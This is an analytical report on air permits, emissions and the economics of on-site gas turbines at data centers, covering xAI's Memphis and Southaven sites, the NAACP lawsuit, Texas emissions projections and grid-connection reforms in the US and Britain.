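Under the Clean Air Act, a company normally needs a permit before it builds a plant that will pollute the air. A state or local agency usually issues the permit, under rules that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. The difficulty of the process depends mostly on whether the plant counts as a major source.

A single-cycle gas plant in an area with acceptable air generally counts as a major source at 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. The threshold is lower in places with poor air and for some types of plant. Any plant is a major source of hazardous pollutants at 10 tons a year of formaldehyde. A major source has to use the best available controls, model its effect on local air and go through a public comment period. This process can take a year or more, while minor sources get a quicker review.

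The test uses the plant's potential to emit, not its expected emissions. A developer can lower that potential by accepting legally binding limits on fuel, running hours or emissions, and many do so to stay below the threshold. This isn't necessarily evasion, since neighbors also benefit if the limit leads the developer to install good catalysts. But the threshold gives developers a reason to describe one large plant as several small ones, and regulators have to decide which machines count as one plant.

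Different rules apply to portable engines. A generator that a contractor tows between building sites can count as a "nonroad engine", which the federal government regulates mainly through standards for its manufacturer. It generally loses that status if it stays in one place for 12 months. The exemption made sense for small machines that move around, but a data center can run dozens of trailer-mounted turbines as a power station.

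Actual emissions may be much lower than the permit limit because some machines are spares, or higher if a catalyst fails. Large plants often measure nitrogen oxides continuously, while regulators usually rely on occasional exhaust tests to check formaldehyde. The concentration that people breathe also depends on the wind, the distance from the plant and other sources of pollution, so it can't be determined from a permit limit or an exhaust test alone.

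In Texas, the air permit is in practice the main state approval that can affect the largest private power projects, according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL). Yet many developers get a version with very light requirements. Simon (2026), in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, found that Texas regulators were letting data centers start up thousands of new pollution sources without public notice or environmental review. Simon's thermal images from late March showed one of 10 gas turbines already running at OpenAI's flagship site in Abilene.

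Opponents have begun to challenge such approvals. *Environmental groups threaten Clean Air Act lawsuit over San Antonio data centers* (Davies, 2026) reports that nonprofit groups were preparing to sue over two sites with gas and diesel generators, alleging an attempt to avoid clean air rules. In September 2026, Governor Abbott also told Texas's environmental agency to halt permits for data centers until the audit of the grid queue is complete, according to *Map shows Texas data center boom as pollution warning issued* (Greenwood, 2026). The halt could delay even off-grid plants that don't yet have an air permit.

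### xAI in Memphis

xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of SpaceX, opened its Colossus data center in a former appliance factory in southwest Memphis in 2024. The local grid could not immediately supply enough power, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. It had no air permit for them. The Shelby County Health Department, the local regulator, took the position that temporary turbines didn't need one if they stayed for less than a year.

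By spring 2025 there were about 35 gas turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis. The city's mayor said only 15 were operating, but thermal images commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center showed at least 33 giving off heat. Many of the nearest residents live in Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood that was already close to heavy industry. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, notified xAI that it intended to sue.

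The health department issued a permit in July 2025 for 15 turbines totaling 247 MW. The permit limited them to about 87 tons of nitrogen oxides and 9.8 tons of formaldehyde a year, the latter just under the 10-ton threshold. If the turbines ran at full power all year, the nitrogen oxide limit would equal 0.08 pounds per MWh, which requires effective catalysts.

Evidence about air quality is mixed. Tests done for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they lasted only a few days and didn't cover ozone. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, used satellite data and found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, had risen by 79% around the data center since before it opened. That figure doesn't measure the change in residents' average exposure, because peaks depend heavily on the weather and a satellite measures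 the gas through a whole column of air. The increase is still a reason to doubt that the city's tests were enough to show the air was safe.

### xAI in Southaven

For its second data center, Colossus 2, xAI put the power station across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told the company that its gas turbines would be exempt from permits. According to Stan (2026), *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, the regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months.

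In January 2026 the EPA issued new standards for gas turbines that set looser limits for temporary units but did not exempt them from air permits. In March Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines for xAI at Southaven. That approval doesn't settle whether the company was allowed to run its trailer-mounted turbines without a permit, and the NAACP sued over those in April.

The complaint says xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed turbines between August and December 2025, and that by April there were at least 27, with at least 495 MW of capacity. Stan reports the NAACP's estimate that their nitrogen oxide emissions could reach about 1,700 tons a year, nearly seven times the usual threshold for a major source. If the turbines ran at full power all year, that would be about 0.78 pounds per MWh, ten times the rate in the Memphis permit. Catalysts that removed 90% of the emissions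 would cut the total to 170 tons, below the threshold. The dispute is therefore largely about whether xAI should have had to install such controls before starting the turbines.

Some reports of the case give 35 turbines instead of 27. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) traces the higher number to a statement about "the Colossus site". That number matches the earlier count in Memphis, so the two figures probably describe different places.

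The emissions figures have also grown. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) says the plant can emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, represents the NAACP. Its nitrogen oxide figure is about three times the complaint's, probably because xAI has added turbines since April. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* says the plant "allegedly emits" these amounts, but Earthjustice says it is "able to" emit them, and nobody has published measurements showing that it does.

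xAI's main defense is that it asked the regulator and followed the answer. In June 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the turbines were exempt as mobile equipment, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional because they give private groups the government's power to enforce the law. The company also told a federal appeals court that the US military relies on Grok, its AI model, for targeting.

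The Justice Department supported xAI in the NAACP's pollution lawsuit against the company and claimed the power to end the case itself. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but refused to let it dismiss the suit on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department has since filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can end the case (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

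On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's motion too. Brown found that the state regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but that this view did not bind the court. Brown also found that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules Mississippi has adopted. The ruling lets the case proceed but does not decide whether xAI broke the law or what it would owe. The regulator's advice could still help the company when the court considers penalties.

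The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost at most $45 million, which is small compared with the several billion dollars a year that a data center of this size might take in. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. Whether the penalty deters other developers may therefore depend on how many violations the court counts.

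Brown's ruling doesn't bind courts in other states. But if those courts follow it, developers will have to wait for a permit before starting trailer-mounted turbines, so the turbines will lose part of their speed advantage. Residents near the plant have also brought a separate proposed class action over its noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

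### The Texas projection of a 136% rise

The most widely quoted estimate of regional pollution comes from the Houston Advanced Research Center (HARC), a nonprofit research group. In October 2026, HARC modeled four ways of powering Texas data centers through 2031 and estimated emissions of nitrogen oxides, fine particles, organic vapors, sulfur dioxide and carbon dioxide. It projected that nitrogen oxide emissions would rise 136%, to about their 2004 level.

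News reports disagree about what would cause that rise. Martinez (2026), in *Texas data centers could undo years of progress on air pollution*, links it to gas plants as the main source of power for data centers. Greenwood says the rise, measured against a 2031 baseline without data center growth, would occur if the public grid supplied all the new demand. Greenwood's version is much more likely to be right, because Martinez also reports a rise of nearly 400% for on-site gas.

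| How the data centers get their power | Rise in nitrogen oxides by 2031 |
|---|---|
| Grid power plus on-site wind and solar | 35% |
| Grid power only | 136% |
| On-site gas | Nearly 400% |

The percentages almost certainly refer to emissions from power generation, although Martinez calls them "statewide". Greenwood reports that nitrogen oxides from Texas power plants fell by 67% between 2002 and 2024, to 33% of their 2002 level. A 136% rise from the 2024 level would bring them to 78% of the 2002 level, which is consistent with a return to the 2004 level. Cars, trucks and factories emit much more than power plants do, so total emissions in the state would rise by a far smaller percentage.

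The projection also seems to assume an enormous number of data centers. If their grid power were as clean as everyone else's, a 136% rise would mean they used 1.36 times as much electricity as the rest of Texas. The state generated 563 TWh in 2024, according to the Environmental Integrity Project (2025), so data centers would use roughly 770 TWh, a constant draw of 87 GW. That is more than half of what BloombergNEF's latest forecasts imply for the entire country in 2031. If Texas had a quarter of the national total, the same method would give a rise of nearly 60%. HARC's scenarios are more useful for comparing sources of power than for predicting the amount of pollution.

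Per unit of electricity, the on-site gas scenario adds about three times as much nitrogen oxide as the grid scenario. EcoPortal's *El auge de los centros de datos en Texas* (2026) reports HARC's finding that on-site gas engines could emit up to four times as much as grid power. Such ratios are plausible for machines with weak controls, but they wouldn't apply to turbines that met the Memphis limit of 0.08 pounds per MWh, because US grid power emits several times that much on average.

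### Comparing on-site plants with the grid

A data center that draws power from the grid also causes air pollution, near the power plants that supply it. If the extra demand keeps an old coal plant running, people near that plant breathe more sulfur dioxide and fine particles, and a well-controlled gas turbine at the data center might do less harm overall. On-site gas will usually do more harm than a new combined-cycle plant with modern catalysts or a wind farm. As with carbon dioxide, the relevant comparison is with the grid plants that would otherwise run more, not with the grid average.

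The comparison depends on location as well as tons emitted. A turbine a few hundred feet from houses exposes people to more pollution than the same turbine in an empty part of West Texas. Large power stations usually have tall stacks, which give exhaust more time to mix with clean air before it reaches the ground, while trailer-mounted turbines have short ones. A tall stack helps the closest neighbors most and makes less difference to ozone and fine particles that form far downwind.

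Health studies try to account for this by estimating where the pollution travels, how many people breathe it and how many more of them become ill or die. They then put a monetary value on the harm. Early deaths from fine particles usually make up most of it. Cork and Dominici estimate that the Vantage plant in Virginia would cause $53 million to $99 million of harm a year if it emitted as much as its permit allows. If that meant running all eight turbines at full power all year, the harm would be about $46 to $86 per MWh, more than the turbines' fuel costs.

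That figure is gross, so it does not subtract the harm to people's health, perhaps across several states, from the power plants that would otherwise have supplied Vantage. Even if the net effect were small, the people living beside the turbines would be worse off, because the cleaner air would benefit people near other plants.

Good catalysts can greatly reduce the harm from air pollution while letting developers keep on-site power. They add cost and can lengthen the permit process, as Nebius found in New Jersey, but the cost is small compared with the revenue from opening a data center early. Developers are therefore more likely to object to the delay than to the expense. Regulators could reduce the conflict by approving plants with good pollution controls faster, instead of exempting plants without them.

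## Whether temporary plants would keep running

Many developers describe their gas plants as bridge power, meaning a temporary supply until the grid connection arrives, but BloombergNEF warns that some will keep running afterward. Few sites have reached that point. The best-documented are xAI's two data centers in Memphis. xAI kept gas as backup at the first and reportedly plans to make it the main source of power at the second.

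### The two arguments

The case for calling the plants temporary is that developers pay extra for on-site gas to open sooner, and will have no reason to keep paying the extra once the grid can supply the site. This holds only if the grid connection arrives, it can power the whole site, and grid power is still cheaper by then.

BloombergNEF warns that the economics of temporary gas plants "may encourage them to keep operating well into the future". By the time a data center connects to the grid, the owner has already bought the plant and can't recover the money by switching it off. The owner therefore compares the price of grid power with the cost of running the plant, which is much lower than the cost of building and running it. The warning doesn't predict how many plants would keep running.

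The grid connection may also come late. Data Center Frontier's *Onsite Power for Data Centers*, a sponsored article that promotes fuel cells, says data centers often rely on turbines and engines "for much longer than planned" because transmission lines take years to build. The article may be biased, since fuel cells compete with turbines and engines, but the waits in Virginia and Ohio make its claim believable.

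If a grid connection covers only part of a site's demand, the gas plant would keep supplying the rest. Such partial connections could become common if the grid stays short of power. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, forecasts that developers will add 84 GW of US data centers in 2030, up from 21 GW in 2026, and that behind-the-meter power will supply well over half of the new ones from 2028. BloombergNEF expects much slower growth. The 84 GW that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2030 alone is more than two-fifths of the total BloombergNEF expects the country to have by 2035. If BloombergNEF is right, the shortage could be much milder than SemiAnalysis predicts.

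### Running costs and the grid bill

Rabobank's *The marathon* puts the full cost of on-site gas power at $101 to $107 per MWh in year five, compared with about $86 for grid power. A developer who had not yet bought a plant would pick the grid. But the full cost includes the price of the plant, which an owner has already paid.

At $4 per MMBtu, the gas for one MWh costs about $39 in a single-cycle turbine at 35% efficiency and $30 in a piston engine at 45%. If maintenance adds $10, running the plant costs $49 or $40 per MWh. Staying on gas would save $37 to $46 per MWh compared with the grid, or $32 million to $40 million a year for a data center that draws a constant 100 MW. Gas would have to rise to about $8 to $10 per MMBtu before the grid became cheaper. A carbon price would narrow the gap, but Texas, where many of the plants would be, doesn't have one.

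This calculation assumes that running the gas plant eliminates the owner's entire grid bill, but often it doesn't. Latitude Media's *Behind the meter generation is picking up traction* cites the real estate firm JLL on "take-or-pay" terms, under which large customers must pay for 85% of the power they requested even if they don't use it. JLL believes such terms have encouraged developers to build their own gas plants. But once a developer has signed up for grid power, the terms discourage it from running a gas plant, because it would pay twice for much of the same electricity.

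Britain has a carbon price and much more expensive grid power. For each MWh of electricity, an engine at 45% efficiency burns 2.2 MWh of gas and emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At illustrative prices of £30 per MWh for gas and £70 per tonne for carbon, the fuel costs £67 and the carbon £28. Adding £10 for maintenance brings the running cost to £105 per MWh. Very large business users in the UK paid about £218 per MWh for grid power in the second half of 2025.

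The table shows what an owner would gain or lose per MWh by staying on gas.

| Share of the grid bill the owner avoids | US engine | US single-cycle turbine | British engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Saves $46 | Saves $37 | Saves £113 |
| Half | Saves $3 | Loses $6 | Saves £4 |
| None | Loses $40 | Loses $49 | Loses £105 |

Many US owners may be close to the middle row, since a utility can make its charges for lines and power stations take-or-pay but bill for energy only as it is used. Such an owner would do best to switch from hour to hour, buying from the grid on windy nights and burning gas when power prices spike. In West Texas, where the pipelines out of the gas fields are often full, gas prices have at times been negative. A plant there could run for little more than the cost of maintenance.

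British owners are probably closer to the top row, because much of a British bill depends on how much grid power the customer uses. But gas-fired power stations often set Britain's wholesale electricity price, and the best of them are more efficient than an on-site engine, so the engine's power can't be much cheaper than wholesale power, if it is cheaper at all. Most of the saving comes from avoiding network charges and levies, which the government could decide to collect from sites that generate their own power.

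### Using both

The comparison so far applies if grid power would replace gas, but an owner with enough chips could use both. Thomas estimates that a data center takes in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, which is more than $1,100 for each MWh it uses. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* gives a wider range, $9 million to $25 million, and puts the premium for on-site gas at 2 to 6% of revenue.

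With revenue like that, a difference of $40 per MWh matters little. An owner who has 100 MW of gas power and gains 100 MW from the grid would rather run 200 MW of computers than switch the gas off, provided the site has room and customers want the computing. The gas plant keeps running because power is scarce, even where the grid is cheaper. If computing prices fell or power became plentiful, the owner would again compare the gas plant's running cost with the grid bill.

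### Reasons to stop

An owner who no longer needs a turbine can also probably recover part of its purchase price by selling it, because turbines are in short supply. A 100 MW site might have 160 MW of generators that cost $272 million. If they would sell for half that, an owner who keeps them gives up $136 million, which would take more than four years to recover at savings of $32 million a year.

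Rented machines are even less likely to stay, because returning them ends the rent. Recovering the cost of the equipment over five years could require a rental company to charge around $62 per MWh. Fuel and maintenance add $49, for a total of about $111, well above Rabobank's grid price of $86.

A machine that is sold or returned may keep emitting, since its next user may be another data center waiting for the grid. Canary Media reports that in May 2026 Elon Musk bought APR Energy, which runs more than a gigawatt of portable turbines. An owner with several sites can move turbines like these from one site to the next.

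A major overhaul is a natural time for owners to stop running a plant. Small industrial turbines typically need one after about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years of continuous running. The $10 allowed for maintenance includes saving for that work, but an owner whose grid connection arrives just before an overhaul is due can cancel it. Fuel cells also need expensive new parts every few years.

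Another reason to switch to the grid is that it absorbs data centers' rapid swings in demand more easily than on-site plants do. According to Latitude Media, BloombergNEF noted that xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, reported performance problems after starting up.

Climate pledges could influence the largest companies, especially Microsoft, whose deadline is 2030. Air permits will probably have less effect unless regulators tie them to the grid connection. A bridge plant needs a permit to run nearly all the time while it is the only source of power, and the permit doesn't automatically become stricter when another source becomes available.

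### Backup, peak hours or all year

An owner who keeps the plant may still use it very little. Single-cycle turbines powering a 100 MW data center emit about 420,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide if they run all year. At the same output, they emit 24,000 tonnes in 500 hours and less than 5,000 tonnes in 100 hours, or about 1% of the full-year figure. The number of plants kept after a grid connection would therefore be a poor measure of their emissions.

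Backup can be worth paying for even if the plant hardly runs. At the latest capacity price in grid operator PJM's region, $333.44 per megawatt-day, a 100 MW customer would pay about $12 million a year. The charge depends largely on how much power the customer draws in the few hours when demand is highest. An owner who ran the gas plant only in those hours could avoid much of the charge and spend perhaps $500,000 on fuel and maintenance for 100 hours. If half the grid bill is unavoidable, running the turbine only in those hours is a much better use of it than running it all year.

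Other owners could do the opposite and buy from the grid only when their own machines fail. Both arrangements include a grid connection and a gas plant, and they differ only in how many hours the plant runs. While the shares of power from each source were still changing, a developer could describe either one as "gas with grid backup" or "grid with gas backup."

### Contracts and plans

The few known contract terms suggest that some plants will run longer than is usual for temporary power. Nebius's power agreement for its fuel cells in New Jersey lasts ten years. If Nebius must pay for the power whether or not it uses it, it would have little reason to stop using the fuel cells before year ten, even if it got a grid connection in year four. Suppliers need long contracts to finance the equipment at a reasonable price, so developers who want gas power for only a few years may have trouble getting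 shorter ones.

Rabobank recommends strategies that keep an owner's options open instead of committing capital to one grid outcome over a 30-year asset life. A plant that can last 30 years could run for decades after a five-year wait, though its lifespan doesn't show that the owner intends to run it that long. Amazon has said it plans to move its West Texas site to grid service, but that plan doesn't commit it to shutting down the turbines.

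Some developers don't plan to connect to the grid at all. The law firm Troutman (2026) describes large technology companies and energy companies working together on "island-moded", or off-grid, data centers. If these sites run on gas, the gas plants are their permanent power supply unless the owners change their plans.

In Britain, the seven secured gas connections appear large enough for sites to run on gas every day, though a developer could want that for only a few years. Once a developer has paid for the engines and a pipe of that size, it is cheaper to keep using gas. Anthony at GridteamAI calls the description of gas as a bridge "a fair account of what developers say they intend", and the applications probably can't establish more than that.

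BloombergNEF expects most data centers to have grid connections, and recent events support this. Colossus 2, the only off-grid facility that Latitude Media counted in July 2026, connected to the grid in November, and Vantage has agreed to connect its gas-powered site in Virginia. But that expectation covers data centers in general, most of which have no gas plant, and a grid connection doesn't prevent an owner from burning gas. BloombergNEF's podcast page says developers are still weighing what role the plants could play after a grid connection.

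Growing demand can extend the life of a power plant that its owner has already paid for. In BloombergNEF's 2025 outlook, a third of the gas capacity expected to supply new data center demand came from existing plants that would close later than planned or not at all, according to Latitude Media. Those plants are a rough precedent for temporary ones. They already have a grid connection and can sell to anyone, so their owners have more reason to keep them open than the owner of a private plant with one customer.

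### What xAI did in Memphis

Colossus 1 is the clearest case of a site that moved from gas to the grid. *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026) summarizes a CNBC documentary about it. xAI had planned to run the data center on leased turbines, but swings in the data center's power demand were damaging them. The company then got a larger grid connection from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, and kept gas units and batteries as backup.

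This supports the bridge argument, but xAI seems to have switched largely because the turbines couldn't meet its needs, so its decision doesn't show what an owner would do with a gas plant that worked well. Engineers have since learned more about pairing batteries with generators, which could make it easier for later sites to stay on gas.

Colossus 2 started operating in January 2026 on gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026), Musk announced on 29 November that TVA had connected it to the grid, adding nearly a gigawatt. Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* confirmed the connection the next day and noted the very large battery system at the site.

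Nguyen's *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI had agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines at its Southaven facility. The NAACP had counted only 27 in April. The company expected the removal to take a year, according to Campbell's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (2026). Bennett's *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility* (2026) reported that the first 11 had been shut down by the end of August, but dozens were still running in September, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (2026).

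xAI isn't giving up gas there, however. Less than three weeks before the grid connection, Mississippi's permit board upheld its approval of 41 permanent turbines for the site, as Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, reported. A count of temporary turbines would show gas disappearing from Southaven, although permanent machines are due to take over.

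The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* (2026), reports that xAI plans to use a dedicated gas plant as the main source of power and gradually raise the grid's share. It puts the data center's planned size at more than 1.2 GW. The new grid connection of nearly 1 GW could supply about four-fifths of that, so gas would need to remain the main source only if the connection is limited or the campus grows. Growth seems likely, since xAI intends to use the new power for more chips and plans to expand further around Southaven.

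If xAI follows this plan, it will keep running Colossus 2's permanent gas plant and use the grid connection to expand the data center. Neither TVA nor SpaceX immediately answered Focal News's questions about the terms of the connection or the expected peak load, so outsiders can't yet work out how much of the grid bill xAI could avoid by burning gas.

### Data that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be monthly fuel use and electricity output at each site, from a year before its grid connection to several years after. If gas-fired output fell by 95% or more at most sites, the plants would have become backups. If it fell by only half, or fell only when gas was expensive, BloombergNEF's warning would largely be right. Data on grid purchases over the same period would show whether a site that kept burning gas was using it to replace grid power or to run more computers.

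Much of this information is hard to get. The main federal survey of US power plants covers only those with a grid connection, so it can miss an off-grid plant's output in the years needed as a baseline. Air regulators often collect yearly emissions reports, which could fill part of the gap. Researchers would also need to know the minimum payments in grid and gas contracts and who owns the machines, because these determine which row of the cost table applies.

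Colossus 2 could provide the first good test in 2027, once xAI has removed its temporary turbines and had a full year of grid power. Vantage's site should follow in about 2028 and will show whether the company keeps its written agreement to dismantle the turbines. xAI's choices in Southaven will be better evidence of what an owner does without such an agreement.

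## Faster connections and cleaner substitutes

Developers will probably give up on-site gas only for an alternative that supplies power about as soon. Governments and grid operators are trying to shorten the wait for a full grid connection, and some now offer a partial connection earlier. Developers can also replace much of the gas with solar power and batteries.

BloombergNEF judges connection policies on how simple they are, how much they burden developers, whether strong evidence shows they speed up connections, and whether data centers end up with cleaner power. It considers most of the policies too new to judge on speed.

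### Rules that thin out the queue

Maturity requirements make applicants show that a project is real, for example with land rights or planning permission. They are easy to run, and a serious developer will have the documents anyway. But a speculator can also get land rights by buying an option on a field, and BloombergNEF finds minimal evidence that strict requirements lead to faster connections. Britain's test for large customers is fairly basic. *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, says these customers must meet only a "readiness" criterion, whereas power plants must also fit within regional caps.

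Financial commitments put the applicant's money at risk through fees, deposits or minimum bills. BloombergNEF sees stronger evidence for these, and its main example is Ohio Power (AEP Ohio). Since July 2025 the utility has required large new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. Its pipeline of requests fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW.

The tariff cut AEP Ohio's queue by more than half, but that doesn't mean anyone got connected sooner. The remaining 13 GW appears to be the same 13 GW that the utility told PJM it could not reliably serve until late 2031. The wait is still about six years because the utility has to get new lines built. A more accurate queue should help it plan the right lines, but data centers won't benefit until those lines are built.

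Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that similar tariffs are taking shape across the country. People involved told Martucci that public opposition, shifting state policies and the way utilities make money are complicating the work. US utilities generally earn a regulated return on what they build, so turning away customers with doubtful projects weakens their case for profitable new lines and power plants.

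### Ofgem's proposed fee

In July 2026 Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, proposed a commitment fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per MW for data centers of 40 MW or more, equal to 2.5 to 7.5% of the average cost of building one. A developer would provide security for the fee when it accepts a connection offer, get it back when the site starts drawing power, and lose it if the project drops out. A 100 MW site would need to put up £24 million to £71 million. Ofgem compares this with much lower amounts of about $50,000 per MW in Texas, $70,000 in Georgia and €40,000 in Spain, where it understands the effect on the queue has been limited.

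Projects above 50 MW account for about 71.5 GW, nearly all of Britain's data center queue. Their developers would together need to post £17 billion to £51 billion in security to keep every place. Many would presumably give up some of theirs, especially firms that assemble sites to sell them.

Ofgem modeled the fee's effect on a hypothetical 100 MW data center that earns a return of 14.7% a year. The return falls to 14.5% with the lowest fee and a connection in 2029, and to 13.0% with the highest fee and a connection in 2035. Ofgem concludes that viable projects would not suffer materially, but in the second case the project's net present value, or what its future profits are worth today, drops by a third, from £127 million to £84 million. The model assumes a cash deposit, the most expensive way to provide the security. Even so, the fee costs the most for serious developers with the longest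 waits, who already have the strongest reason to consider gas.

The fee may also add less than it seems to, because Ofgem is considering a cut in the security that customers provide against the cost of connecting them. In a sample of 19 projects, that security averaged 11.2% under the current method and would average 0.2% of building costs under the proposed one. If both percentages are shares of building costs, the average project would have less money tied up than it does now, even with the highest commitment fee. But a developer who quit would lose the whole fee, while the existing security covers only what the network companies have spent.

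Developers would also have to show at set stages that they have a credible customer, have ordered electrical equipment with long delivery times, and have the money and skills to finish. Showing that they have a credible customer could be hard without a firm opening date.

Of 120 respondents to an earlier consultation, 76 supported a fee of some kind. Only 18 favored a lump sum, compared with 36 for a fee that grows over time. Ofgem still preferred the lump sum because it is simpler and deters speculators from the start. It planned to decide in late 2026, so the fee can't have shortened any waits yet.

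Ofgem expects the effect to resemble that of Britain's earlier queue reform, which it credits with bringing some projects forward by six years on average. However, that reform evidently did not make connection dates reliable. *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) reports that the connection queue fell from more than 700 GW to 283 GW, but that 210 of the 340 projects with protected dates face a change of date or connection point. *UK grid connections reform mishandled, regulator finds* (2026) describes an official assessment that the reform failed on multiple counts.

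### Choosing who connects first

Where capacity is scarce, a grid operator can choose among applicants instead of taking them in order. Germany, Spain and Singapore do this, and Singapore also requires data centers to serve national objectives. BloombergNEF notes that none of the three countries considers price, although the French utility EDF does in a tender for its own sites. Spain's ranking by sustainability is the most likely to favor clean projects. But ranking applicants doesn't add capacity, and those who lose may turn to gas.

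In a cluster study, the operator examines many requests together and splits the cost of upgrades among them. A single withdrawal then doesn't set off a chain of repeated studies, though a large withdrawal can still force the operator to redo the group study. BloombergNEF finds no evidence yet that Batch Zero, the Texas version, has helped, which is unsurprising given its delay.

Special zones steer data centers to places with spare grid capacity and offer them faster permits. Britain has designated five AI Growth Zones, each meant to support more than 500 MW. In *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, the UK government promises that its measures will cut the time to get power by up to five years and save a 500 MW data center up to £80 million a year. For a site drawing full power all year, the maximum saving would be about £18 per MWh, or 8% of what very large business users have been paying.

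The five-year saving is a target. It is plausible where a substation already has room, but such a site would probably have had a shorter wait than most anyway. Energy UK (2026), the energy industry's trade body, also warns that giving data centers priority could divert resources from the upgrades that renewable projects need. That would delay the grid's shift to clean power.

### Bring your own generation

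BloombergNEF thinks that such rules can speed up grid access, but that their climate impact depends on the conditions attached. Many US regions accept a new gas plant on its own, whereas Ireland also requires additional renewable energy equal to 80% of annual demand.

For a data center that draws a constant 100 MW, or 876,000 MWh a year, a new combined-cycle plant would emit about 290,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than the 420,000 tonnes from single-cycle turbines on site but still a large new source of emissions. An Irish developer could build the same plant but would also need about 701,000 MWh of new renewable power, roughly the output of 270 MW of wind turbines. If all of that renewable power replaced gas power elsewhere, net emissions would fall to about 58,000 tonnes.

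The real saving would be smaller, because annual matching lets wind power from a stormy January offset gas power from a still week in July. The grid may also have no use for the extra power on very windy nights.

A developer who orders a large gas turbine now won't receive it until about 2031. Batteries are much quicker to install and can cover the few hours when the grid is most short of power. In March 2026, Michigan regulators approved nearly 1.4 GW of storage contracts to help power an Oracle data center, according to S&P Global (2026).

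Canary Media's *A new way to power data centers* describes another option, proposed by RMI. A developer would build new clean power near a "peaker", an old fossil fuel plant that runs only when demand is highest. The peaker already has a grid connection that is unused most of the year, and it could cover the hours when the clean supply falls short. Running an old, dirty plant a little more could produce lower emissions than running a new one all year, provided the developer builds the clean power.

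### Federal action in the United States

In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national rules for connecting customers above 20 MW to transmission lines. He suggested 60-day studies for customers that agree to reduce their use on request. FERC's main step since then came in June 2026, when it ordered the regional operators to justify or reform their own procedures.

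*Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) reports that developers instead face a more fractured set of rules than ever, which may be another reason for a company deciding where to build to prefer a private plant. FERC's approval of non-firm service for large customers of the Southwest Power Pool, reported in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, could help quite soon.

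### Britain's covenant and the gas exception

HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) encourages all data centers to meet its five tests, and requires "strategic" ones to meet them if they want extra government help. Permission to use gas is meant for a smaller group. "Exceptionally strategic" sites will be able to run on-site generation, such as gas turbines, while they wait for the grid, according to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026). The covenant is voluntary, so it doesn't by itself stop other developers from seeking permission for gas plants.

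BusinessGreen's *British Datacentre Covenant* (2026) reported that the announcement raised fears about fossil fuel generation the same day. Campaigners have since called the covenant toothless, and the government has replied that exceptions will be extremely limited. According to Alexander, the covenant's stated purpose for on-site power is to "bridge the gap to grid connections", which is also the justification American developers give.

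The exception's importance depends on how many sites qualify. The government wants 6 GW of AI data center capacity by 2030, and each gigawatt that ran constantly on gas engines would emit about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The covenant calls for strategic sites to report their energy use and emissions annually. If the reports separate on-site generation from grid power, they would show whether a bridge plant kept running after its site was connected to the grid.

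### How a flexible connection works

Suppose a 100 MW data center wants to connect where the local grid can spare 100 MW nearly all the time, but only 70 MW in the 50 hours when demand is highest. A firm connection would have to wait for a new line. With a non-firm connection, the data center could open now if it agreed to draw 30 MW less in those 50 hours.

The cuts would add up to 1,500 MWh a year, or 0.17% of the electricity the data center uses. The owner could handle them in several ways:

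- **Slow down the computers.** At the revenue Thomas estimates for AI data centers, the lost computing would be worth about $2 million a year. Training jobs can often pause and resume, so the real loss could be smaller.
- **Install batteries.** Supplying 30 MW for four hours takes 120 MWh of storage, which might cost $30 million. The same batteries could smooth the site's sudden swings in demand.
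- **Run backup generators.** Most data centers already have them, so this costs little, but they usually burn diesel.

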